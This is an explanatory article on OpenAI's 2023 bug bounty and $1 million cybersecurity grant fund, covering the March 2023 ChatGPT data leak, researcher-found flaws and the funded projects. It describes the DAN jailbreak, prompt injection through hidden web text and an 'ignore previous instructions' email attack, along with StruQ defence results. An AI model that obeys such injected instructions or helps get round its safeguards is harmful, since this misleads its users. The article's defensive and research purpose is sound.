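# OpenAI's bug bounty and $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program of 2023

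## OpenAI's security before the bounty, November 2022 to March 2023

On 11 April 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a bug bounty that paid outside researchers $200 to $20,000 for reporting flaws in its software. The bounty did not cover prompts that made its models misbehave. On 1 June OpenAI added the Cybersecurity Grant Program, a $1 million fund for projects that used AI for cyber defence.

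A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Such offers are common in the technology industry, as Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI will pay people to report vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*. The company first publishes a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for reports on. A researcher who finds a flaw within that scope reports it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Staff at the company, or at a platform it hires (OpenAI hired Bugcrowd), then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, within scope and not already reported. They also rate its severity, usually starting from a standard scale. OpenAI would use Bugcrowd's scale but make the final decision on each rating, according to Security Affairs. Payment depends on the rating, so a flaw that gives an attacker access to other people's accounts earns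 far more than one that reveals a software version number.

Probing another company's servers can break the law, so a company that runs a bug bounty offers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith. In return, researchers accept coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately and publish it only after an agreed time or a fix. Until April 2023, OpenAI asked researchers for coordinated disclosure without paying them.

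### Software flaws and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. In early 2023, as SC Media recounted in *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*, users got GPT-3.5 to produce slurs by giving it the role of a different AI called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". An engineer can fix an ordinary software flaw by changing the faulty lines of code and testing the result, but a jailbreak has no such lines to correct, because the model's tendency to refuse is spread across a vast number of numerical parameters set by training. Further training can block one wording while a slightly different one still works.

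That makes jailbreaks awkward for a bounty. Triage staff would have to decide whether a prompt is new or a variation on an old one, and whether the output is harmful enough to matter. OpenAI called harmful or unwanted model output "model safety issues" and said they "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023).

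Prompt injection lies somewhere between the two. An attacker places text in a model's input, for instance by hiding it in a web page that the model reads, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Albert counted jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injections in *Report 8*, an issue of his newsletter on prompts. The usual reason for distinguishing them is that a chatbot's user carries out a jailbreak but is often the victim of an injection.

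### The fault of 20 March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and began selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. It had not planned for a mass product. Its representatives later told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that the company had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and launched the subscription to deal with crashes under heavy use. The authority's order, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), records both statements and is also a second source on what went wrong in March 2023.

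On Monday 20 March some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. Four days later, in a published post-mortem, OpenAI traced the fault to the way its servers fetched account data.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They reached Redis through redis-py, an open-source Python library that maintains a pool of open connections, assigns one to each request and reuses it afterwards. Each connection works like a pair of queues. The server adds queries to one and takes replies from the other, matching replies to queries only by their order.

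Suppose the server requested Anna's account details, then cancelled the request after sending it but before receiving the reply. The connection went back into the pool with Anna's details still on their way. The next request to use that connection concerned Ben, and the server took the first reply in the queue, which was Anna's. Usually the leftover data were the wrong type for the new request, so the server returned an error and Ben had to try again. Occasionally the type matched, and the server treated Anna's data as valid and showed them to Ben.

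This weakness did little visible harm while cancellations were rare. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning somebody else's data. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, a user reported the anomaly at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours later, and no outside attack was involved. The regulator described the mechanism somewhat differently from OpenAI, writing that faulty code in the system that distributes traffic duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and attached them to the wrong users' queues. OpenAI's account is more specific, and the patch it sent to the maintainers of redis-py supports it.

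Besides chat titles, users may have seen the first message of another user's new conversation if both were active around the same time. The more serious leak exposed paying customers' personal and billing details. Some subscription confirmation emails sent between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. went to the wrong people and showed the type and last four digits of another customer's card. Subscribers who opened the subscription management page during those hours might also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date. Full card numbers did not leak.

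OpenAI said that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during the nine-hour window. Press reports often shortened this statement misleadingly. OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose data somebody else actually saw was "extremely low". It could not rule out a few similar leaks before 20 March, though it had confirmed none.

OpenAI tested its patch extensively and added a check that data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. It searched its logs to identify the affected users and notified them. It also improved its logging to detect a recurrence and enlarged the Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under load. Users got back all but a few hours of their chat history.

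A bounty would probably not have caught this fault much sooner, because the change that triggered it was only hours old and the leak appeared at random in traffic that no outside researcher controlled.

### What Nagli, Fathi and rez0 found

Within days of the outage, outsiders reported flaws that were much closer to ordinary bounty work. Around 24 March Gal Nagli, founder of the security company Shockwave and an active researcher on Bugcrowd, reported a way to take over ChatGPT accounts. It was a known type of attack called web cache deception. Many websites keep copies of harmless files on a caching server to deliver them faster. The attacker tricks that server into storing a private page, then reads the copy. At ChatGPT the private page contained a user's name, email address and access token, the credential that shows the server a user has logged in.

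OpenAI responded quickly by configuring the caching server not to store that page. Ayoub Fathi, another researcher, got around this repair and found that the same weakness affected all of ChatGPT's programming interfaces, so an attacker could access conversation titles and full chats. He then worked with OpenAI on a complete fix, as SecurityWeek's Arghire reported in *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*. Neither man received a reward, because OpenAI did not yet have a bug bounty programme.

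SecurityWeek contradicted itself on whether anybody used these flaws against real accounts. On the day the bounty opened, Naraine wrote in *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Ready to Pay Hackers for Security Flaws* that attackers had been exploiting the takeover flaws "in the wild", but offered no evidence, and later in the same article wrote only that the flaws "could have allowed" takeovers. Arghire's earlier report and Paganini's (2023) *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT* used only the weaker wording.

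The claim about ChatGPT accounts lacks good evidence, and a mix-up is the most likely explanation for it. In the same week, the security firm GreyNoise warned that OpenAI's sample code for plugin developers included an outdated version of MinIO, a file-storage program, with a flaw that attackers were exploiting elsewhere. GreyNoise said it knew of nobody targeting the ChatGPT examples, SecurityWeek reported in *ChatGPT Data Breach Confirmed as Security Firm Warns of Vulnerable Component Exploitation*.

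OpenAI introduced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch current information or use other companies' services, on 23 March in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). The next day a hacker who goes by rez0 announced that he had found more than 80 unreleased plugins, including a "DAN plugin" and one for cryptocurrency prices. In the post, which Tsai reproduced on his blog, rez0 explained that the only checks on who could use the plugins ran on the user's side of the connection, where the user can alter them. Restricting access reliably requires checks on the server. The discovery exposed product plans but gave no access to anyone's data, so it was much less serious than Nagli's.

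In a public reply to rez0's post, Nagli said he would help OpenAI "catch these edge-cases" in future if the company offered a paid bug bounty, SC Media reported.

### Disclosure, expert testing and Brockman's tweet

OpenAI already had a way for researchers like Nagli to report vulnerabilities privately. When it announced the bounty, OpenAI (2023) described it as building on "our coordinated disclosure commitments". Judging by Nagli's and Fathi's experience, researchers could expect a fast reply.

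The company had put more visible effort into testing its models. From August 2022 it recruited outside experts to red-team GPT-4 (deliberately attack it with OpenAI's consent), which it released on 14 March 2023. More than 50 took part, with backgrounds ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law, education and cybersecurity. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for. It also said that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases" and that it had made the model less vulnerable, but not immune, to attacks such as jailbreaks.

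Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that alarming results in the chemistry testing enabled OpenAI to keep such answers out of the public version. Aviv Ovadya, one of the testers, thought the method insufficient by itself. He got ChatGPT to write scam emails and conspiracy propaganda on the first attempt, Futurism reported, and he urged companies to give defenders early access to their models and the resources to use them. Neither his criticism nor the experts' work had much bearing on the failures of late March, because the cybersecurity testing of GPT-4 examined how the model might help an attacker, while Nagli and rez0 had attacked the website and the interfaces around the model.

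On 16 March, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, mentioned paying outsiders in a Twitter reply to Alex Albert, the newsletter writer, who also ran a website that collected jailbreaks. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," Brockman wrote, adding that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program/network of red-teamers". The company's public attitude to jailbreakers was generally relaxed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models.

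Vumetric's *ChatGPT Security* (2023), a short item on a news aggregator, presented the programme as a response to the account-takeover and data-exposure flaws but gave no evidence. Brockman's tweet, sent four days before the outage, is weak evidence that the programme was already in preparation, because he was writing to a jailbreaker about attacks on models, which the April bounty would not pay for. OpenAI's announcement named no incident as the reason. The March failures may have hastened or shaped the bounty, but no public evidence shows that they did.

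### Italy's order and the intrusion that OpenAI kept quiet

Press coverage of the leak led the Italian regulator to open an inquiry, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Associated Press (2023) described the result as a temporary block on ChatGPT "in the wake of a data breach". The regulator also objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on those data, produced inaccurate statements about individuals and did not check users' ages.

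On 11 April, the day OpenAI announced the bounty, Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, set out its terms for lifting the order. According to its statement *ChatGPT*, published the next day, OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them. The terms covered privacy notices, the legal basis for training, ways to object to the use of personal data or correct errors, age checks and a public information campaign. None required OpenAI to test its security or reward people who reported flaws. OpenAI met enough of the terms for ChatGPT to return to Italy, as IAPP reported in *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

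The dispute over the breach lasted much longer. EU law gives a company 72 hours to notify the competent data protection authority of a leak that may put people at risk. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March, before it had an Irish subsidiary, and expected that authority to inform the others. The Italian authority held that OpenAI should have notified it directly, since 440 people in Italy were potentially affected, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for this and other violations. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the order and the fine on 18 March 2026. It ruled that the Italian authority should have handed the case to the Irish one, because OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland by the time of the Italian decision. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the notification rule or any other.

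In another breach, early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The breach was not public until July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous sources, in an article that The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

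Executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, the month the bounty opened. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Some employees were less reassured. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said that it appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of his subsequent claims about its work. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the newspaper that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

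## The bug bounty of April 2023 and how researchers received it

OpenAI published the rules of its bug bounty on Bugcrowd's website on 11 April 2023. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that the rules ran to about 2,500 words and that some paragraphs began "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." Most of the text described an ordinary bounty for a web company, but under one unusual rule, nothing the models wrote would count as a flaw by itself.

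### Systems in scope

TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* listed six groups of targets: ChatGPT, the API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models), API keys, the research organisation, company data at outside firms, and OpenAI's other sites.

For ChatGPT, the scope included the chat service, logins, subscriptions and payments. OpenAI accepted reports of common web security flaws, which GBHackers, a security news site, listed in some detail. These included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another user's browser, and SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. OpenAI also wanted reports of data leaks, failures to check who a user is or what they may do, and any way to run queries on models it had not released. Nagli's account takeover in March would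 have qualified.

An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies a paying customer. A stranger who finds one, for instance in publicly posted code, can use the models at that customer's expense. Researchers had to report exposed keys through a different form, as Hollingworth noted in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI announces new bug bounty for its AI systems*. A separate form makes sense because OpenAI can deal with an exposed key by cancelling it, without changing any code.

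The outside firms supplied ordinary business software. Naraine's examples included Google Workspace, Trello, Salesforce and the payment company Stripe. A company that keeps documents and project boards with such suppliers can accidentally leave them open to the public, and OpenAI wanted to know if it had done so. Some reporters misread this part of the rules. *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure* (Mc Gowran, 2023) described the suppliers as third parties that used OpenAI's technology, but it also quoted the limit OpenAI set on testing them, which was "looking for confidential OpenAI information". OpenAI had no authority to invite anyone to attack Google or Stripe.

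That lack of authority also helps settle a disagreement about plugins. Naraine wrote that the scope included third-party plugins as well as OpenAI's own. Paganini (2023) explained more fully in *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* that researchers could test OpenAI's plugins, such as Browsing and Code Interpreter, and plugins they created themselves, but not plugins that other people had developed. Pringle likewise mentioned only plugins "created by OpenAI".

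Paganini's version is almost certainly right. It is more specific, and a third-party plugin relies on its developer's servers, which OpenAI could not authorise strangers to probe. Researchers who built their own plugin could test how ChatGPT handled it without touching anyone else's system. They could check, for example, whether ChatGPT would send the plugin's requests to an unrelated website, one of the faults on OpenAI's list. Naraine may have shortened "plugins you create yourself" too far.

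### The price of a flaw

OpenAI initially rated most flaws using Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, which gives each common kind of flaw a priority, with P1 the most serious. According to GBHackers, a P4 flaw earned $200 to $500, a P3 up to $1,000, a P2 up to $2,000 and a P1 between $2,000 and $6,500. Paganini reported that OpenAI made the final decision and could depart from the taxonomy based on an attack's likelihood or impact, but had to give a detailed explanation to any researcher whose finding it downgraded.

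The advertised maximum of $20,000 applied to a single finding. OpenAI's announcement offered up to that amount for "exceptional discoveries", and TechRadar reported that each group of targets had its own pay scale, with only some scales going up to $20,000. That variation would make no sense if the figure were a limit on a person's earnings. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* gave a range of $200 to $6,500 for each flaw and "a maximum researcher payout of $20,000", which sounds like a cap on one person's total earnings.

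Most likely, the ordinary scale went up to $6,500, and $20,000 was the most OpenAI would pay for a single exceptional flaw in its more important systems. OpenAI did not say what would make a discovery exceptional, and it declined to comment when TechTarget asked about the payment scale.

Some journalists thought the rewards were small. Engadget pointed out that Google had paid as much as $201,337 in a single reward and that Apple offered up to $2 million for defeating Lockdown Mode, a setting that hardens its devices against targeted attacks. SlashGear's *ChatGPT Gets Its Own Bug Bounty Program* called OpenAI's reward "modest" and noted that Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, offered six-figure sums for critical flaws. The comparison with Apple is a little unfair, since breaking the strongest protection on a phone is much harder than finding most website flaws. Still, ChatGPT had reached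 100 million users within two months of its release, and the usual maximum of $6,500 was low for a flaw that might expose their conversations.

### Exclusions and the exception for real security effects

BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced the passage on model behaviour at length. OpenAI gave four examples of safety issues that it would not reward:

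- jailbreaks and other ways around the model's safeguards
- getting the model to say bad things to the user
- getting it to explain how to do bad things
- getting it to write malicious code

A second list dealt with hallucinations. The word usually refers to false statements that a model presents as fact, but in all of OpenAI's examples the model pretends to do something bad, to give away secrets or to be a computer running code. Listing these was practical because a chatbot imitating a computer can print convincing but invented files and passwords, and an inexperienced tester may believe that he has broken into a server.

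Ordinary users found it confusing what counted as a bug. In *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, someone asked whether useless web references and errors in biography and history qualified, saying that almost every query produced some. Another user pasted the list of exclusions in reply. Its examples did not include plain factual errors, but OpenAI also had a general rule that put anything to do with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope".

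OpenAI made one exception to the general rule: it would pay if the issue also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service within scope. For example, if a user persuaded the model to describe breaking into OpenAI's servers, the result was only text and earned no bounty. But if a user's prompt led Code Interpreter, the plugin that let ChatGPT write and run programs, to run a program that reached data on those servers, OpenAI could confirm the effect in its own systems, and the report should have qualified.

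The exception also mattered for prompt injection, because OpenAI was paying for the effect on a system or its users, not for the method. Hidden text on a web page would probably have qualified for a reward if it made a plugin disclose the user's private data, but would have earned nothing if it made ChatGPT insult the user.

OpenAI provided a separate form for all other reports about model behaviour and offered no reward for them. It told researchers not to submit these reports through Bugcrowd, explaining that the form would send them to the staff who could use them to improve the model.

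The remaining exclusions were more conventional. *OpenAI Unveils New Bug Bounty Program to Fortify Cybersecurity* (Constantinescu, 2023) listed several, including flooding a service with traffic, trying common passwords on many accounts, phishing OpenAI's staff and using stolen credentials. TechTarget also listed flaws in dormant open-source projects.

### Are jailbreaks bugs?

OpenAI said it left out model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and addressing them often took "substantial research and a broader approach". It was making one claim about repairing jailbreaks and another about counting them.

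The claim about repair was true in 2023, but it does not justify refusing to pay. A bounty pays for information, and OpenAI evidently found this information useful, because it asked for the same reports through the unpaid form. Companies also pay for reports of ordinary flaws that take months of redesign to fix.

The harder problem is telling whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. A bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, but jailbreaks are so easy to reword that OpenAI might have paid for the same one repeatedly.

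Melissa Bischoping, a director of security research at the software company Tanium, defended the exclusion on more practical grounds. She told SiliconANGLE that companies often limit a program's scope so that they can assess and follow up on every report, and that they may adjust it later. In her view, leaving a category out did not mean that OpenAI was neglecting it internally. She also considered malicious code from ChatGPT a real risk, but said the risk lay in the model itself and seldom qualified as a specific bug.

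Her point about workload is persuasive for a programme in its first week, because anyone with a ChatGPT account could try a jailbreak and send in the result, while finding a flaw in a login system takes some skill. But a heavy workload is a reason to handle jailbreaks separately, with different staff and rules. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI should pay for them.

Alex Albert, the jailbreak collector Brockman had replied to in March, was disappointed. In a newsletter headed "OpenAI's jailbreak lip service", he suggested three reasons why the company would probably never pay for jailbreaks: it was already getting the work for free, it did not consider jailbreaks a significant concern, and there were too many variations to reward.

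He acknowledged that he had benefited from the unpaid work himself, thought jailbreaks were a minor issue while models remained so limited, and agreed that the variations were countless. But he expected jailbreaks to matter much more once models became powerful, and he pointed out that the variations shared recurring themes and tactics, which OpenAI could reward.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. Albert reasoned that the company must have measured this on a finite, representative sample of requests, and he proposed paying people whose jailbreaks ended up in the sample used to test GPT-5.

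Part of this reasoning is weak. Albert thought the 82% figure would make no sense if the number of jailbreaks were infinite, but a percentage can be estimated from a sample, however large the whole is, and a request for prohibited content need not involve a jailbreak. The proposal is better than the argument for it. A test set has a definite number of entries, and OpenAI would choose which to add, so it would know exactly what it was paying for. The drawback is that a researcher might have to wait until the next model to learn whether he had earned anything.

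Albert doubted that OpenAI would ever set up such a programme, writing, "If I were a betting man, I'd lean towards no." But by July 2026 OpenAI (2026) was running a private programme on biological risks that offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI still excluded jailbreaks from its public bounty for safety problems.

### The confidentiality rule

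Researchers had to keep the details of a flaw confidential "until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team", according to the rule Pringle quoted. SiliconANGLE reported that the team aimed to authorise release within 90 days of receiving a report. Other outlets described an outright ban on disclosure. The South African technology site htxt wrote that any bugs would "need to remain private", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT Vulnerabilities* reported that hackers could not release information about what they found.

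The rule, as Pringle quoted it, allowed publication only with OpenAI's permission. Many researchers who practise coordinated disclosure set a deadline to pressure the vendor and publish when it expires, whether or not a fix exists. OpenAI's 90 days were instead a target for its own staff, and the reported rules did not entitle researchers to publish after that period.

Katie Moussouris, founder and chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that the nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. She said the best researchers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements in return for pay that "isn't guaranteed at all". She was also concerned about flaws that OpenAI might choose not to fix, which could still pose a significant risk and which she thought the public should know about. TechTarget also mentioned two older complaints about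 such agreements, that they deprive researchers of credit and that they let vendors patch flaws silently.

OpenAI promised to credit anyone who reported a unique vulnerability, but only if the report led to a change in code or configuration. The promise did not cover the flaws that worried Moussouris. If OpenAI read a report and chose to change nothing, the researcher had no promise of credit and still needed permission to publish. Publishing without permission would break the rules and put safe harbor at risk.

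Moussouris was speaking as the programme opened, before OpenAI had shown how it would handle requests to publish. She objected to the power that the rule gave the company, and she was right about that. In a more accommodating policy from November 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised to coordinate a disclosure timeline with the researcher once it had a fix or sufficient mitigation in place.

### Praise, and the first day's rewards

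Most of the other early comment was favourable. Casey Ellis was the warmest, telling Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI's decision was "huge" and that the transparency of the approach would help build users' trust. Ellis founded Bugcrowd, which was running the programme for OpenAI, so his praise counts for little as independent evidence. The programme also kept its findings confidential, which weakens his point about transparency.

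The magazine's other interviewees had no such obvious stake. Zaira Pirzada, an adviser at Lionfish Tech, called bounties one of the most efficient ways for a company to secure its products and traced them to the browser company Netscape in 1995. Mike Thompson, who manages information security at the internet provider Zen Internet, thought a bounty was urgent because "insane giddiness" about ChatGPT had overshadowed its risks. Jake Moore of the security company ESET was less enthusiastic, saying that the programme would not deal with every line of attack but was another useful tool. The interviewees mostly endorsed bug bounties in general, and nobody discussed the pay or the confidentiality rule in the published remarks.

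Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, called the bounty "an essential part of our commitment to developing safe and advanced AI", Bloomberg reported. That is reasonable if it refers to protecting accounts and data, but it overstates the bounty's role in the safety of the models, since the bounty mostly excluded their behaviour.

The day after the launch, Pringle reported that more than 500 people had signed up and that Bugcrowd's page showed 14 rewarded flaws, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Those figures imply a total of $18,025. One reward of $6,500, the top of the ordinary scale, made up more than a third of that total, and the other 13 averaged about $887.

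Most of the 14 rewards were between $200 and $300, well below even that lower average. If eight were in that range, the five others besides the largest must have averaged at least $1,825. On Bugcrowd's scale, this suggests one very serious flaw, a few fairly serious ones and a majority of minor ones. Outsiders could judge the flaws only by the size of the rewards, because the confidentiality rule covered the details.

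All this may not have happened in one day. SC Media presented the 14 rewards as the first day's result, but htxt described the average as covering the previous three months. Three months may only be the standard period for which Bugcrowd displays the figure. Some of the rewards could be older if OpenAI first tried out the bounty with invited researchers, as companies sometimes do, but there is no report that it did.

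The first reports also got fast answers. About 75% of submissions received a decision within three hours, according to Bugcrowd data cited by SC Media, and Pringle put the average at two hours. Those times include rejections, which can be quick when a report is plainly out of scope. Neither article gave the number of reports that Bugcrowd rejected.

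## The Cybersecurity Grant Program from June 2023 and what it funded

Seven weeks after opening its bug bounty, OpenAI launched the $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program to fund people who defended other organizations' and individuals' systems. OpenAI wanted defenders to benefit from the newest AI "first and most", ways to measure how good AI models were at cybersecurity, and a better-informed discussion of AI and cybersecurity.

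OpenAI also challenged the old saying in cybersecurity that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. It agreed that attackers face fewer constraints, but argued that defenders have something more valuable, "coordination towards a common goal of keeping people safe". This argument is weak because criminals also coordinate, by selling each other tools and stolen passwords, and a well-coordinated defender can still lose to one flaw that everybody missed.

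Attackers have the advantage largely because checking every line of code and every login takes far more work than finding a single mistake. OpenAI's list of project ideas suggests that AI could reduce this advantage by making the checking much easier.

The list had 16 ideas. Six were about making software safer, for example by finding flaws in source code, patching them automatically or moving old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors. Seven were about detecting and studying attacks, from sorting security alerts and spotting scam messages to setting up decoy systems that trap intruders. Two were about helping organisations check their security against formal standards and helping ordinary users adopt good habits. The last was confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to hide data from the people who operate the machines.

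Of the 16 ideas, only the GPU one was about protecting AI systems themselves. None mentioned prompt injection, although OpenAI soon funded research on it. The list also had no ideas for measuring what models could do, even though that was one of the program's three aims.

### The terms

OpenAI offered grants in increments of $10,000, so the fund could cover at most 100 grants. OpenAI could pay in cash, API credits (prepaid use of its models) or "equivalents". Credits are less useful to a researcher than cash because they can't pay a student's salary, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) prohibited grantees from selling, transferring or redeeming them. Credits probably also cost OpenAI less, since it only has to pay to run the model.

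OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools and methods, and it would not consider offensive security projects "at this time". It expected grantees to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit. Applicants had to disclose related research and other funding, and OpenAI could use their names and project descriptions in its publicity.

Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals, but this gave them limited protection. In its terms, OpenAI told them not to send anything confidential. A later form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, also required them to accept that OpenAI might develop or fund an identical project. Such a clause protects a funder that already has similar work under way, but it gave a small company with a valuable idea a reason to describe it vaguely.

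### More than a thousand applications and 28 grants

The number of applications is a better guide to what researchers thought of the programme than early press coverage. Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, in SecurityWeek, restated the terms and quoted nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI reported more than 600 applications in *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (20 June 2024) and said the response had exceeded its expectations. By 26 March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

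That is an acceptance rate of at most 2.8%. The low rate may partly reflect how easy it was to apply, since anyone aged 18 or over could submit a proposal and the later form had a 3,000-word limit. The same form mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds", which suggests the number of applications kept growing after March 2025. OpenAI has not published a newer count of grants.

OpenAI has not published the size of individual grants, the total it spent or the split between cash and credits. If each of the 28 projects received the $10,000 minimum set by the original terms, OpenAI spent $280,000. If it spent the whole $1 million on them, the average grant was about $35,700. Either amount is small for university research, but useful for adding to a project that already had other funding.

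OpenAI's 2024 post named eight recipients, and its 2025 post named none, so the two posts leave 20 of the 28 unidentified. The eight were five university groups, two companies and one individual:

- David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on defences against prompt injection.
- A Boston University group worked on getting models to find and fix flaws in code.
- A group at MIT worked on automating red teaming.
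- Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth looked for ways to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data.
- Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied AI agents that respond to network intruders by themselves.
- CoGuard used AI to find badly configured software.
- Mithril Security built a prototype for running models on hardware that hides users' data even from administrators.
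- Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro taught journalists, students and investigators of atrocity crimes to use language models.

Three of the eight (Wagner, Breuer and Mithril) were working on weaknesses in AI systems themselves, a much larger share than the original list of ideas would suggest. OpenAI shifted its priorities in the same direction in March 2025. Two of the five new priorities were preventing models from leaking private training data and making AI agents more resistant to attack. The other three were software patching, detecting and responding to sophisticated intruders, and connecting AI reliably with security tools. OpenAI also introduced microgrants of API credits for quickly trying out ideas.

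### Prompt injection at Berkeley

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that Wagner's group developed, and lists OpenAI among its nine funders. The paper doesn't mention the grant programme, but the grant probably helped fund the work.

They compared prompt injection to an old trick on the telephone network. Phone exchanges once used a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line to detect that a caller had hung up. A hacker known as Captain Crunch realised he could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce it. The exchange could not distinguish commands from sounds made by the caller because both arrived on the same line. A language model has a similar weakness when an application combines the developer's instruction and the material to be processed into a single piece of text.

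Suppose an application uses a model to check whether an email is trying to sell something. If the email ends with an order to ignore previous instructions and answer no, the model may follow it. StruQ defends against this in two ways. First, a program in front of the model labels the application's instruction and the email with reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the email so the sender can't forge them. Second, StruQ trains the model on both ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, which the model should ignore.

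The researchers tested StruQ on two open models, Llama and Mistral. Hand-written attacks succeeded against the defended models less than 2% of the time. One of the strongest, which adds a fake answer so that the model treats its first task as finished, worked on undefended Llama in 96% of cases and on the defended version in none. Warning undefended Llama in the prompt not to follow instructions in the data only reduced the attack's success rate to 83%. StruQ had almost no effect on the quality of Llama's ordinary answers.

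Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the defence cut the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack that used another language model to refine its wording, but only from 97% to 58% for one that used Llama's internal calculations to search for effective text. That search took about 256,000 queries for each example, so few attackers would use it for an ordinary email. Still, the defence failed against it more than half the time, and Chen and colleagues said that it was "not yet fully secure".

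StruQ also doesn't suit chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer can put instructions and data in separate fields, but people in a conversation are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

Several months after the first version of StruQ, Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give different levels of authority to the developer, the user and the output of outside tools. OpenAI used it in its GPT-4o mini model. Chen and colleagues considered it a generalisation of their own scheme. The similarity and the timing don't prove that OpenAI took the idea from Berkeley.

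### Code flaws at Boston University

OpenAI's 2024 post named Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun as the Boston researchers. All three had worked on *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023), a discouraging study published that December, which tested eight language models on 228 pieces of code. The team wrote 48 of these, took 30 from real software and made the other 150 by altering code in ways that should not have confused a careful reader. The study credited other funders and not OpenAI, so it describes the problem the group was facing and can't count as a result of the grant.

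All the models often reported flaws in code that programmers had already fixed. They also changed their answers from one run to the next, and sometimes gave a wrong explanation for a correct answer. GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, answered incorrectly in 17% of cases after changes to the code such as renaming a function or adding a call to a standard library. Giving vulnerable code a function name that included "non_vulnerable" made models more likely to call it safe.

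In one example, a program passed a database query and the user's input separately, which is the standard protection against SQL injection. None of the models traced the query and input through the code correctly, and GPT-4 reported a flaw that wasn't there. If a tool often reported false flaws, checking them would take up much of the time it was meant to save.

These results are now out of date. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a later paper from the same Boston lab, used the newer OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini to reproduce flaws from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The system reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of about $2.77 each. The researchers chose flaws published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

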